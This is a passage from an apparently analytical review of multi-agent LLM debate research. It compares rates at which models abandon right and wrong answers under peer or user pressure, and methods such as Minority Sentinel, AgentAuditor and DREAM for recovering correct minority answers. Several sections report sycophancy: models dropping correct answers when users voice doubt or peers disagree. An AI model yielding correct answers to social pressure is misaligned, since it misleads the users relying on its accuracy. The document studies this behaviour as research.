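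The same instruction looked far better when the experimenters gave it only to agents whose initial answers were right. Among the 20% of these agents most at risk, it cut harmful adoption from 53% to 39% and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. But the experimenters already knew these agents were right, so making them less likely to change their answers could hardly reduce accuracy.

Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off across their 23 models. They measured how often each model kept a right answer when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one, and how often it switched to a right answer when its peers unanimously gave it. Every prompt that required an immediate answer and significantly helped models keep right answers also made them significantly less likely to accept corrections. The strongest previously published prompt raised the rate of keeping right answers by 7.9 points on MMLU and lowered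 the rate of accepting corrections by 15.3 points.

Asking models to work through the question before answering partly avoided the trade-off. When Hussain and Nielbo did this, both rates rose, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on the MMLU subjects whose answers the models could derive themselves. On hard science questions and factual recall, it involved the same trade-off as the other prompts. Free-MAD's prompt also tells agents to explain their own reasoning, and to disregard the majority. That prompt may well make answer changes more trustworthy on problems the agents can solve, but there is little reason to expect the same on questions where they have nothing to check an answer against.

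### Challenging a single model

A user who doubts a model's answer puts similar pressure on the model without a group. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports that models challenged repeatedly changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers by the fourth turn and only about 10% of their right ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 5, well above the ratios in the GPT-4o experiment.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) compared each conversation in which the user made a challenge with a copy that left the challenge out. In one set of problems, a model had to track two counters through many steps and judge whether the final value was above or below a threshold.

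One test replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's previous answer with a complete written calculation, either correct or with one planted error carried through to a wrong result. When the user wrote that the answer didn't seem right, the model abandoned the wrong result in 57% of its replies and the correct one in 6%. When the user only asked whether it was sure, the figures were 38% and 4%. In both cases, the likelihood ratio for abandoning a wrong result versus a correct one was above 9.

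When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its own right answers more often than its wrong ones, by 16.5 points after subtracting the changes in the control. When the user only asked whether it was sure, it abandoned wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points. Whether a change was evidence for or against the abandoned answer therefore depended on how the user worded the challenge.

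The two models differed partly in whether they redid the calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, the share of Sonnet's replies with visible calculation rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Under the confident opinion, most of Haiku's changes came without visible calculation, and it switched in 98% of the replies that had none. A written recalculation is therefore a better sign of a good change than the change alone, but a scoring rule based only on the answers cannot take it into account.

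Other challenge experiments measure how often models correct wrong answers, which is easy to confuse with how often they leave them. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two very small models open trivia questions and then pushed back. The models replaced about 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. These low correction rates do not show that wrong answers were more stable, because a model can also replace one wrong answer with another. The results do show that answers adopted under pressure were usually wrong.

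### How far the rates carry over

Rates of answer change vary so much between models that a rate measured on one can't safely be applied to another. On the MMLU-Pro questions where each model's copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers when asked again alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.83% when it saw its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made its answers more stable. For that model, subtracting the rate without peers from the debate rate would give a negative peer effect.

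In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an argument for a wrong option after each right answer. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, and a change in its answer could be almost no evidence that the original was wrong, since it hardly ever kept a right answer.

The gap between abandoned and adopted answers is more consistent. Hao and colleagues counted peer-following changes for eight combinations of model and benchmark, including their main one. Calculated from those counts, the share of changes in which the abandoned answer was wrong ranged from 69% to 85%, and the share in which the adopted answer was right ranged from 23% to 43%. Seven of the eight combinations have fewer than 200 changes each, and leaving rates for those seven cannot be calculated from the published counts.

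The main results also come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in groups of identical copies that exchanged answers once. In a longer debate, agents that have already changed their answers may behave differently from those that have not. Multiple-choice questions also make an adopted answer more likely to be correct, because an open question offers many more wrong answers to move to. Newer or steadier models may produce fewer answer changes to score. The five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o.

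## Which way answers move in ordinary debates

The GPT-4o experiment followed identical agents through a single exchange. Five other studies cover debates that mix models, run for more rounds or use other tasks, and their results differ on whether answers move towards the truth. In some, harmful changes outnumber corrective ones. Even in those debates, an agent's abandoning an answer can be evidence that the answer is wrong, because the number of changes of each kind depends heavily on how many agents started out right.

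### Groups that lost accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three agents, using every combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT was the most accurate model on its own and Mistral the least. The agents answered questions from CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), MMLU, and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics with open answers), then revised their answers twice. Each result averages five runs of 100 questions. The table shows the change in majority-vote accuracy from before the debate to after it, in percentage points.

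| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
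| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |

Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 settings, including every group on CommonSenseQA. Most of the standard errors are between 1 and 3 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%, below what either model scored alone. Six of the nine gains were on GSM8K, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation more easily than a claim about everyday life. Having a majority of strong agents did not guarantee improvement, since a group of two GPT agents and one Mistral agent did slightly worse after debate on all three tasks.

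Over all rounds, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and most agents that began with a wrong answer never corrected it. Agents with right answers were also less resistant to changing them in the second round than in the first. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to social pressure. Some agents with right answers by then had only just adopted them, which may also matter.

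Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each right answer, and that their goal was to maximise it, did not significantly reduce harmful changes. In many cases, these changes increased.

### Counting chances as well as changes

Harmful changes may outnumber corrective ones because more agents start out right, so an excess of harmful changes doesn't show that right agents are easier to move than wrong ones. A single GPT-4o-mini agent answered 93.2% of the GSM8K questions correctly. At that accuracy, harmful changes would outnumber corrective ones even if wrong agents were ten times as likely to correct themselves as right agents were to switch to a wrong answer.

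*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each kind of change by the number of agents that could have made it. Its "Correction Preference Lift" is the probability that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round, divided by the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. In the earlier notation this is *bc*/*a*, the likelihood ratio of leaving multiplied by the share of departing wrong agents that reach the right answer.

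Four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated each question, giving initial answers and then revising them four times. The ratio of a wrong agent's chance of recovering to a right agent's chance of going wrong was 0.85 on 90 AIME problems, 1.28 on GPQA-Diamond, and 4.31 on 200 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. On AIME, then, a right agent was somewhat more likely to go wrong than a wrong agent was to recover, while the opposite was true on the other two benchmarks.

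Raw counts of corrective and harmful changes would rank AIME above TruthfulQA. Fewer than a third of the AIME answers were right, so wrong agents had more than twice as many chances to change as right agents. The published accuracies imply that corrective changes outnumbered harmful ones by about two to one on AIME. On TruthfulQA, more than three quarters of the answers were right, so the ratio was only about five to four, even though wrong agents were over four times as likely to recover as right agents were to go wrong.

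*The Cost of Consensus* separately reports the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, which it calls the vulnerability rate, and the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, which it calls the recovery rate. In each debate, ten copies of one model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, and all other tests used 100. The table gives the rates for the last revision.

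| Benchmark and model | Vulnerability | Recovery | Recovery divided by vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 0.73 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 0.15 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 1.2 |

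Here too, the higher rate can go with the smaller count. On MMLU-Hard, Ministral's recovery rate was higher than its vulnerability rate, but about 61% of its answers were right before the last revision, so more answers were exposed to harmful changes than to corrective ones. Of every 100 answers, roughly 9 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. On GSM-Hard, Llama's recovery rate was lower than its vulnerability rate, but only about 36% of its answers were right beforehand, so it made about 5 corrective changes for every 4 harmful ones.

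*The Cost of Consensus* describes Qwen's changes on MMLU-Hard as constructive on balance, because recovery exceeded vulnerability, and attributes the disappointing result to the group vote. The arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation, that the changes produced almost no net gain for the vote to erase. About 60% of Qwen's answers were already right, and at that level the two rates produce almost equal numbers of corrective and harmful changes.

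### Whether leaving still counted against an answer

The last column of the same table gives a lower limit for the likelihood ratio of leaving. The vulnerability rate counts every right agent that left its answer, but the recovery rate leaves out wrong agents that moved to another wrong answer.

In the three settings where that figure is above 1, an agent leaving an answer was evidence against it, though the margin for Ministral on MMLU-Hard is small enough to be chance. In the other three, the result depends on what share of the agents that left a wrong answer switched to the right one. The likelihood ratio for Llama is above 1 on GSM-Hard if that share was below about 73%, and on MMLU-Hard if it was below 74%. The share was about half in the GPT-4o experiment, so leaving was probably evidence against Llama's answers too.

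Ministral's answer changes on GSM-Hard, by contrast, were very weak evidence about whether the abandoned answers were correct. Agents with the right answer gave it up 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio could not have exceeded about 1.4 even if every agent with a wrong answer had changed it. The ratio falls below 1 if more than 15% of the wrong agents that changed their answers switched to the right one.

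Bao and colleagues compare leaving rates more directly, among agents in a majority of at least three out of four. Their measure, "Asymmetric Majority Escape", is the rate at which agents left wrong majorities minus the rate at which they left right ones. In ordinary debate it was 4.6 points on AIME, 3.7 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.1 on TruthfulQA, so agents were more likely to leave a wrong majority than a right one on all three tasks. This held even on AIME, where wrong agents were less likely to switch to the right answer than right agents were to switch to a wrong one. Both can be true if many wrong agents left for another wrong answer. Leaving a majority on AIME was therefore evidence that the old answer was wrong, but much weaker evidence that the new one was right.

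The difference between how often agents abandon wrong answers and how often they abandon correct ones does not show how strongly abandoning an answer indicates that it was wrong. A gap of 4.6 percentage points could come from rates of 6% and 1.4%, which would make abandonment strong evidence of error, or from rates of 54.6% and 50%, which would make it almost no evidence.

### Starting in a majority or alone

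In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of agents logic puzzles in which each player is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents had to work out the roles from the players' statements. Most teams had three agents, often of different strengths. Each agent first proposed a role for every player. The team then debated one player at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise that player's role.

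Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents that began in a wrong majority reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, and GPT-5-mini agents did so 30.0% of the time. The rate for the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was 3.6% in one of its teams.

For the two stronger models, leaving a majority was strong evidence that the majority was wrong. They left correct majorities less than 3% of the time and wrong ones at least 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio was above 10. For the weakest model, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 1.2. Scoring all departures equally would therefore give far too much weight to the weakest model's or far too little to the stronger models'. The strong result also comes from puzzles whose answers an agent can check against explicit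 rules.

The puzzles provide less support for scoring persistence. Wu and colleagues report that agents alone with a right answer kept it more readily than agents alone with a wrong answer corrected it. To judge a dissenter that stands firm, however, an observer needs to know whether lone right agents keep their answers more often than lone wrong agents do. Suppose lone right agents keep their answer 60% of the time and lone wrong agents correct theirs 30% of the time. This fits the reported result, but as many as 70% of the lone wrong agents may have kept their answer, in which case standing firm would count slightly against the dissenter. Persistence is certain to count in the dissenter's favour only if the two rates add up to more than 100%.

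Most debates move towards whichever answer starts with more support. In Bao and colleagues' debates, 94–98% of final answers were right when at least three of the four agents began with the right answer, compared with 7–10% when at most one did. When two agents began with the right answer, 93% of final answers were right on AIME, but only 55% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% on TruthfulQA. A wrong AIME answer can be any of hundreds of numbers, so the two wrong agents probably seldom agreed with each other, which left the two right agents as the largest group.

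When only one agent was right, it seldom persuaded the others. Two or more agents were right in the next round in 25% of these cases on AIME and GPQA-Diamond and in 14% on TruthfulQA. A trajectory score could reward a right answer that spreads from one agent to others, but this pattern is uncommon in ordinary debate.

### A different form of exchange

Bao and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated. In their version, TrueMAD, each agent first comments separately on every other agent's response, supporting it, pointing out an error or asking a question. Each agent then reads the answers and the three comments addressed to it, and revises its own answer. As a check, they also ran ordinary debate without the separate comments, using a prompt that asked agents to evaluate one another's answers and offer support or counterarguments.

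| Measure and task | Ordinary debate | Stronger prompt only | Addressed comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery chance divided by harm chance, AIME | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.96 |
| The same, GPQA-Diamond | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| The same, TruthfulQA | 4.31 | 3.92 | 4.81 |
| Extra leaving from wrong majorities, AIME | 4.6 points | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |
| The same, GPQA-Diamond | 3.7 points | 4.9 points | 6.6 points |
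| The same, TruthfulQA | 2.1 points | 4.6 points | 8.8 points |
| Lone right answer gains support, AIME | 25.0% | 33.3% | 55.0% |
| The same, GPQA-Diamond | 25.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| The same, TruthfulQA | 14.1% | 34.3% | 25.0% |

On AIME, the addressed comments reversed the first measure. With the same model and problems, an agent with a wrong answer was now about twice as likely to switch to the right one as an agent with the right answer was to switch to a wrong one. The average accuracy of the agents' final answers rose from 29.8% to 35.4% on AIME, from 54.1% to 58.0% on GPQA-Diamond and from 77.9% to 79.3% on TruthfulQA.

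The comments require twelve extra model calls per round, so some of the gain might come from the added computation. Two controls used the same number of calls, one for general notes on the group's answers and the other for each agent's criticism of its own answer. The controls scored 31.5% and 33.3% on AIME, and both did worse than ordinary debate on TruthfulQA. Addressed comments did best on all three tasks. Bao and colleagues caution that each method generated its own initial answers, so the comparison supports their explanation without proving it. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain, because the AIME test used 90 problems and three runs.

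If the AIME figures are at least roughly right, scoring-rule weights fitted to one form of exchange could be wrong for another, even when the model and problems are the same.

### Agreement after many rounds

*Who Convinced Whom?* tested how repeated exchange affects a group. Three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) debated for three rounds on a new benchmark of 2,400 questions covering knowledge, moral judgment and safety. A control group reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing peers' answers. Accuracy could be measured only on the 1,700 questions with reference answers.

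After three rounds, the majority vote was 1.2 points more accurate than the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points more accurate for Llama, a difference that may be due to chance. Debate also made the groups more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. The share of questions where this happened was 3.1 points higher than in the control for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

These unanimous answers usually matched the initial majority's. When a group began split two to one and ended in agreement, it settled on the majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

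On 600 of the questions, the debate continued for twelve rounds. By then, 94–99% of the groups that began in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control, and agents had almost stopped changing their answers. The paper uses the formula for correlated votes to calculate how many independent votes the three answers were equivalent to. After twelve rounds of debate, the result was 1.02 to 1.07, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9 in whether the agents were right. Without communication, it was 1.70 to 2.10.

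A score that credits agents for keeping their answers would count this one opinion repeatedly. Even with Free-MAD's discount for later rounds, an agent that never changed its answer in a twelve-round debate would add 20 points to that answer's score for round 0 and about 44 for the remaining rounds combined.

### Changes that peers did not cause

In the GPT-4o control, agents changed many answers without any peers, so a reader can't tell from a transcript alone which changes peers caused. Peers may not have caused all the changes that Wynn and colleagues counted, or all of the large gains on the logic puzzles. Teams of three solved 17% of the four-player puzzles before discussion and 69% after it, but the presence of peers was not among the six factors that Wu and colleagues varied. A solitary agent might also have improved by going through the players one by one.

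*The Cost of Consensus* includes the missing comparison with control groups, which revised their answers either alone or after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote.

| Benchmark and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
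| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Revising alone beat debate in all six settings, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, a single initial answer from Qwen was right only 25.6% of the time, so a transcript of its debates would contain many corrective changes, but agents that revised alone made a similar improvement. At least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer to 39.7% of the problems before the debate and to 66.3% after one round. So on at least a quarter of the problems, agents found a right answer that no peer could have shown them. A second attempt may have helped so much because the initial prompt had asked for no more than four lines of working.

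The control also changes how to interpret Ministral's 70% vulnerability rate on GSM-Hard. The group's accuracy was 27.6 points lower after debate than when its members worked alone, but it was also 17 points lower when they were shown unrelated reasoning. Well over half of the drop therefore seems to come from having other text in the prompt rather than from persuasive peer answers. In 100 attempts, the group succeeded when its members worked alone but failed after debate. In 56 of these, more than half of the agents began the debate with the right answer, so a majority vote before it would have been correct.

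Even when a message changes an agent's mind, its wording may not show what effect it had. *Who Convinced Whom?* swapped the labels on an agent's own previous response and a peer's, without altering either text. The models leaned towards whichever response was labelled as their own, and the label's effect was about 40 times as large as the effect of moving the response elsewhere in the prompt.

### Why the results differ

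Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points on every task in the tests by Wynn and colleagues, but gained half a point in *Who Convinced Whom?*. Both studies followed the design of Du and colleagues and compared the vote after debate with the vote before it. The model and group size therefore don't determine whether scores rise or fall. The studies differed in the questions they used and in how they treated answers that a program could not read.

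Unreadable answers can make debate look better or worse than it is. In *Who Convinced Whom?* they were most common in round 0, so counting them as wrong would have made debate look better, and the paper leaves those questions out of its main comparison. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a first attempt on MMLU-Hard limited each response to 350 tokens. Ministral wrote so much after reading its peers that 82% of its last-round responses were cut off before giving an answer. A cutoff like this can make an agent that was right appear to have abandoned its answer. Group accuracy was 40.7% with this limit and 62.0% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

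The base rate explains some of the remaining disagreement. The logic-puzzle agents were right on only 23–35% of puzzles before discussion, so they had few right answers to lose. But accuracy can still fall from a low base rate. Three Mistral agents fell from 34% to 24% on MMLU, about chance on four-option questions. These agents apparently could not tell good answers from bad ones, or could not keep to the required format.

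Mixing models also affects which way answers move, because it determines whose answers the other agents copy. A group of one GPT agent and two Llama agents improved on MMLU, while a group of one GPT agent and two Mistral agents got worse. The group that improved still reached only 68%, compared with 83% for GPT alone. In a mixed group, knowing which model gave an answer may be more useful for judging correctness than knowing which agent changed its answer.

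Prompt wording seems to matter less than one might hope. Neither the promised payoff nor the stronger prompt in Bao and colleagues' tests reliably made changes more accurate. The number of rounds matters more, but not in a consistent direction. Ministral's vulnerability rate on GSM-Hard rose from 55.5% in the first revision to 70.0% in the second, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy in ordinary debate on AIME rose over the first three revisions and then levelled off. Most changes stop over the course of twelve rounds.

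All of these counts come from models well behind the strongest of late 2026. Wynn and colleagues' three models date from 2023 and 2024, as do the Qwen2.5 and Llama models in *The Cost of Consensus*. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, in the logic-puzzle study, are from 2025. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B are newer but small. It is unclear in which direction stronger models would differ. On the logic puzzles, the stronger models were much better at escaping a wrong majority. But when *The Cost of Consensus* repeated its test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, agents adopted the most common peer answer at a rate of 95%, higher than for any of the smaller models.

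## Attempts to recover a correct minority

An agent that alone has the right answer seldom persuades the others in ordinary debate, so an observer has to recover that answer from the record afterwards. Vote counts alone are not enough to identify it. In a group of three, an agent that dissents alone in every round can at best tie under Free-MAD. Newer methods also use what the agents wrote, how certain they were while writing it, or what their internal states represent.

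### How much there is to gain

A method for recovering a correct minority can add at most the share of questions on which some agent is right and the vote is wrong. He et al. measured this share in June 2026 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Three models from different companies debated each question, and 686 of the final votes split two to one. The dissenter was right in 175 of these, or 25.5%. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, so an observer who always knew when to side with the dissenter would have reached 84.3%, a gain of 10 percentage points.

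The gain available without any debate is similar. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three open models each answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the responses only 43% of the time, so no method of choosing among them could have corrected the other 57% of errors.

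*The Cost of Consensus* reports that, with ten copies of one model, the vote scored 5.7 to 32.3 points below the best available answer on GSM-Hard and 13.7 to 24.3 points below it on MMLU-Hard. These gaps overstate how much could be recovered, because a correct answer can appear by chance. Ten agents guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 94% of the time, but the record would not show which one was right.

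### A classifier trained on debate records

The study by He and colleagues used three agents, each with a different role. GPT-4o-mini was a strict auditor, told to change its answer only if it found a genuine error in its own reasoning. Gemini-2.0-Flash was a balanced analyst. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an intuitive challenger whose instructions mentioned that confident-sounding arguments could sway it. All three answered alone and then revised twice, stating each time whether they had changed their answer and why.

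By the published count, always siding with the dissenter would correct 175 wrong votes but overturn 511 correct ones, a loss of 19.16 points. He et al. therefore built Minority Sentinel, a classifier that uses 22 features of a debate to estimate whether the dissenter is right.

Ten features describe how the agents argued. They include how often agents changed position, what share of the majority had switched from the minority's answer, whether the minority kept its answer throughout, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four more describe the vote: the margin, the number of distinct answers at the start, the number at the end, and the number of agents whose final answer differed from their first. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which read both sides' reasoning without access to the correct answer. It scored each side from 1 to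 5, checked for new evidence and logical gaps, and counted the agents that had switched without giving a substantive reason.

The classifier, LightGBM, builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts debates by criteria such as whether the minority received more than one endorsement, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Together they give a probability that the dissenter is right. He and colleagues trained the classifier on four fifths of the splits and applied it to the remaining fifth, rotating until every split had a prediction. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the dissenter's answer replaced the majority's.

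| Benchmark | Questions | Two-to-one splits | Dissenter right | Overturned rightly | Overturned wrongly | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96 | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 5.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 253 | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 137 | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 8.03 |
| MMLU-STEM | 726 | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 | 1.24 |
| TruthfulQA | 210 | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 1.43 |
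| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 332 | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,754 | 686 | 175 | 39 | 9 | 1.71 |

The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them (81%) correctly, while the dissenter was right in only 25.5% of all splits. But it left 136 correct dissenters outvoted and captured only 17% of the available 10-point gain. It did best on GSM8K, where a dissenter can point out a missing step or an arithmetic mistake. On CommonsenseQA, where several answers may be plausible, it found only 3 of the 54 correct dissenters.

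He et al. also had GPT-4o read the full transcripts and choose an answer. This judge corrected the outcome of the vote in 70 cases and spoiled it in 94, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points. The dissenters it sided with were right 43% of the time, so its verdict was evidence in their favour but too weak to justify overturning the vote.

The published losses may be too large. He et al. count the majority as right in all 511 splits where the dissenter was wrong. But on every benchmark except WinoGrande, both could be wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. Their count also fits badly with the totals, since it would mean that on GSM8K the majority was right in 79% of the split votes but only 61% of the others, most of which were presumably unanimous. If 24 of the judge's 94 wrong reversals replaced one wrong answer with another, its reversals caused no net loss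 in accuracy.

A language-model judge can also do much better if it compares the agents' arguments at the points where they diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, which merges the agents' shared reasoning steps into a tree and has a model judge which branch has better support at each fork. On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong and some agent was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary judge. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor agreed with it 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary judge. On problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, AgentAuditor recovered 82% of correct minorities, compared with 73% for the ordinary judge, but those percentages are consistent with a sample of only about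 a dozen questions.

Training AgentAuditor's judge requires labelled questions. The training pairs include correct branches with many supporters and correct branches with few, so that the judge cannot learn to follow the larger group. AgentAuditor does not use answer changes, but it beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average across four kinds of multi-agent system.

### Which features carried the signal

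To see what Minority Sentinel relied on, He and colleagues retrained it on parts of the record. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Features used | AUC | Overturned rightly | Overturned wrongly | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.741 | 39 | 9 | 1.71 |
| How the agents argued | 0.722 | 31 | 9 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o's assessments | 0.680 | 17 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Vote structure | 0.585 | 17 | 8 | 0.51 |
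| All except vote structure | 0.732 | 42 | 11 | 1.77 |

The three features that the trees used most were the difference between the two sides' endorsement counts, the minority's count and the majority's count. A majority deserves less trust when the agents endorse the dissenter's reasoning almost as often as the majority's. The number of agents that had switched without a substantive reason came fourth, and the difference between GPT-4o's two reasoning scores came fifth. None of the four vote-structure features reached the top ten.

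Two of those four could not have helped, because when three agents split two to one, the margin is always one vote and the number of final answers is always two. Only the number of initial answers and the number of agents that changed their answer could vary. The AUC of 0.585 therefore shows that these two counts predict whether the dissenter is right only slightly better than chance.

More detailed information about changes may be more useful. The features on how the agents argued include which side changed and whether the dissenter persisted, but He and colleagues removed features only in whole groups, so their tests do not separate the effect of these features from that of the endorsements. The ranking doesn't show how useful they are either, because it counts how often the trees used each feature. A count with many possible values can divide the debates at many points, so many trees can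 use it, while a yes-or-no feature such as persistence can divide them at only one. The high rank of unexplained switches suggests that a change is more informative when an observer knows what reason the agent gave for it.

### Tuned thresholds and convincing wrong dissenters

He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.95 and, among those that preserved at least 95% of correct majorities, kept the one with the largest gain. They chose the thresholds using the same predictions on which they reported the gains. A high enough threshold overturns almost no majorities, so this procedure nearly guarantees that no benchmark shows a loss. The gains on all six benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for the method.

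With a single threshold for all benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points, or 19 questions instead of 30. That threshold was also chosen on the evaluated data, but every common threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 produced some gain, so tuning probably does not explain the whole effect. He and colleagues repeated the training with 20 random seeds and gained between 1.31 and 2.00 points. The gain was therefore not due to a lucky seed, but every run used the same questions, so the results don't show how the classifier would do on new ones. They also warn of overfitting because some of the sets are small. ARC-Challenge had only 33 splits, and the gain on WinoGrande was a single question.

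He et al. attribute three of the nine wrong reversals to ambiguous questions. In the other six, the wrong dissenter was hard to distinguish from a right one because it held its position, offered seemingly independent arguments or appeared confident. GPT-4o-mini, the dissenter in six of the nine cases, was the agent instructed to resist changing its answer, so its persistence may have come from that role rather than from better evidence. The earlier calculation about experts and unresponsive agents gives reason to expect this kind of error.

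The baselines do not include the strongest of the three models answering alone, which might have done better than the group. Ma and Zhang let eight responses from one model override another model's 16-response vote when enough of the eight agreed. Overrides from a stronger model could improve a weaker one's results. But when the weakest of their three models supplied the 16 responses, the combination always scored lower than a vote over the stronger model's eight responses alone.

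Ma and Zhang also tested fresh evidence, which was more useful. They had each model write eight programs to solve the problem and overrode the vote only when at least six agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.59 votes per hundred and overturned no correct ones. Eight further rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model hardly ever overturned a vote, right or wrong. The programs may have helped because they added a calculation missing from the original responses, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

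### Restoring an answer when certainty falls

A scoring rule that penalizes abandoned answers assumes that a change is probably a correction. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, suspect instead that an agent may have given up a good answer under pressure. If an agent became less certain during the debate, their method restores an earlier answer, from which Free-MAD would deduct points.

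DREAM measures certainty from the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens it wrote. For a response of *n* tokens, the uncertainty is

*u* = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log(probability of each token)

A low value means that the model found its own wording predictable. The method records *u* for each agent in every debate round and finds the earlier round with the lowest value. It restores the answer from that round if

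*u* in the final round − lowest earlier *u* > 0.5 × standard deviation of the agent's *u* across rounds

A judge then receives one answer per agent, either restored or final, and chooses among them. Restored answers appear at the top of the prompt, with an instruction to weigh them equally, because language-model judges tend to favour answers that appear later.

The rule compares a rise in an agent's uncertainty only with the variation in that agent's own uncertainty, so even a trivial rise can trigger it. If the uncertainty is 0.20, then 0.24, then 0.26, the rule restores the first answer because the rise of 0.06 exceeds half the standard deviation, which is about 0.012. If the values were 0.200, 0.204 and 0.206, the rule would still restore the first answer, because the rise and the standard deviation would both be ten times smaller.

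With three rounds, as in the tests, the rule is not very selective. It always applies when the last round is the least certain. When the last value falls between the other two, the rule applies unless that value is in about the lowest 21% of the range. If the three values were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, DREAM would return to an earlier round for about 60% of agents, though this makes no difference if the agent gave the same answer in both rounds.

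The tests used 500 image questions from each of six benchmarks. DREAM also sets each agent's image resolution, so its overall gain of 1.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary debate doesn't isolate the value of restoring answers. Nguyen and colleagues added the components one at a time for three models.

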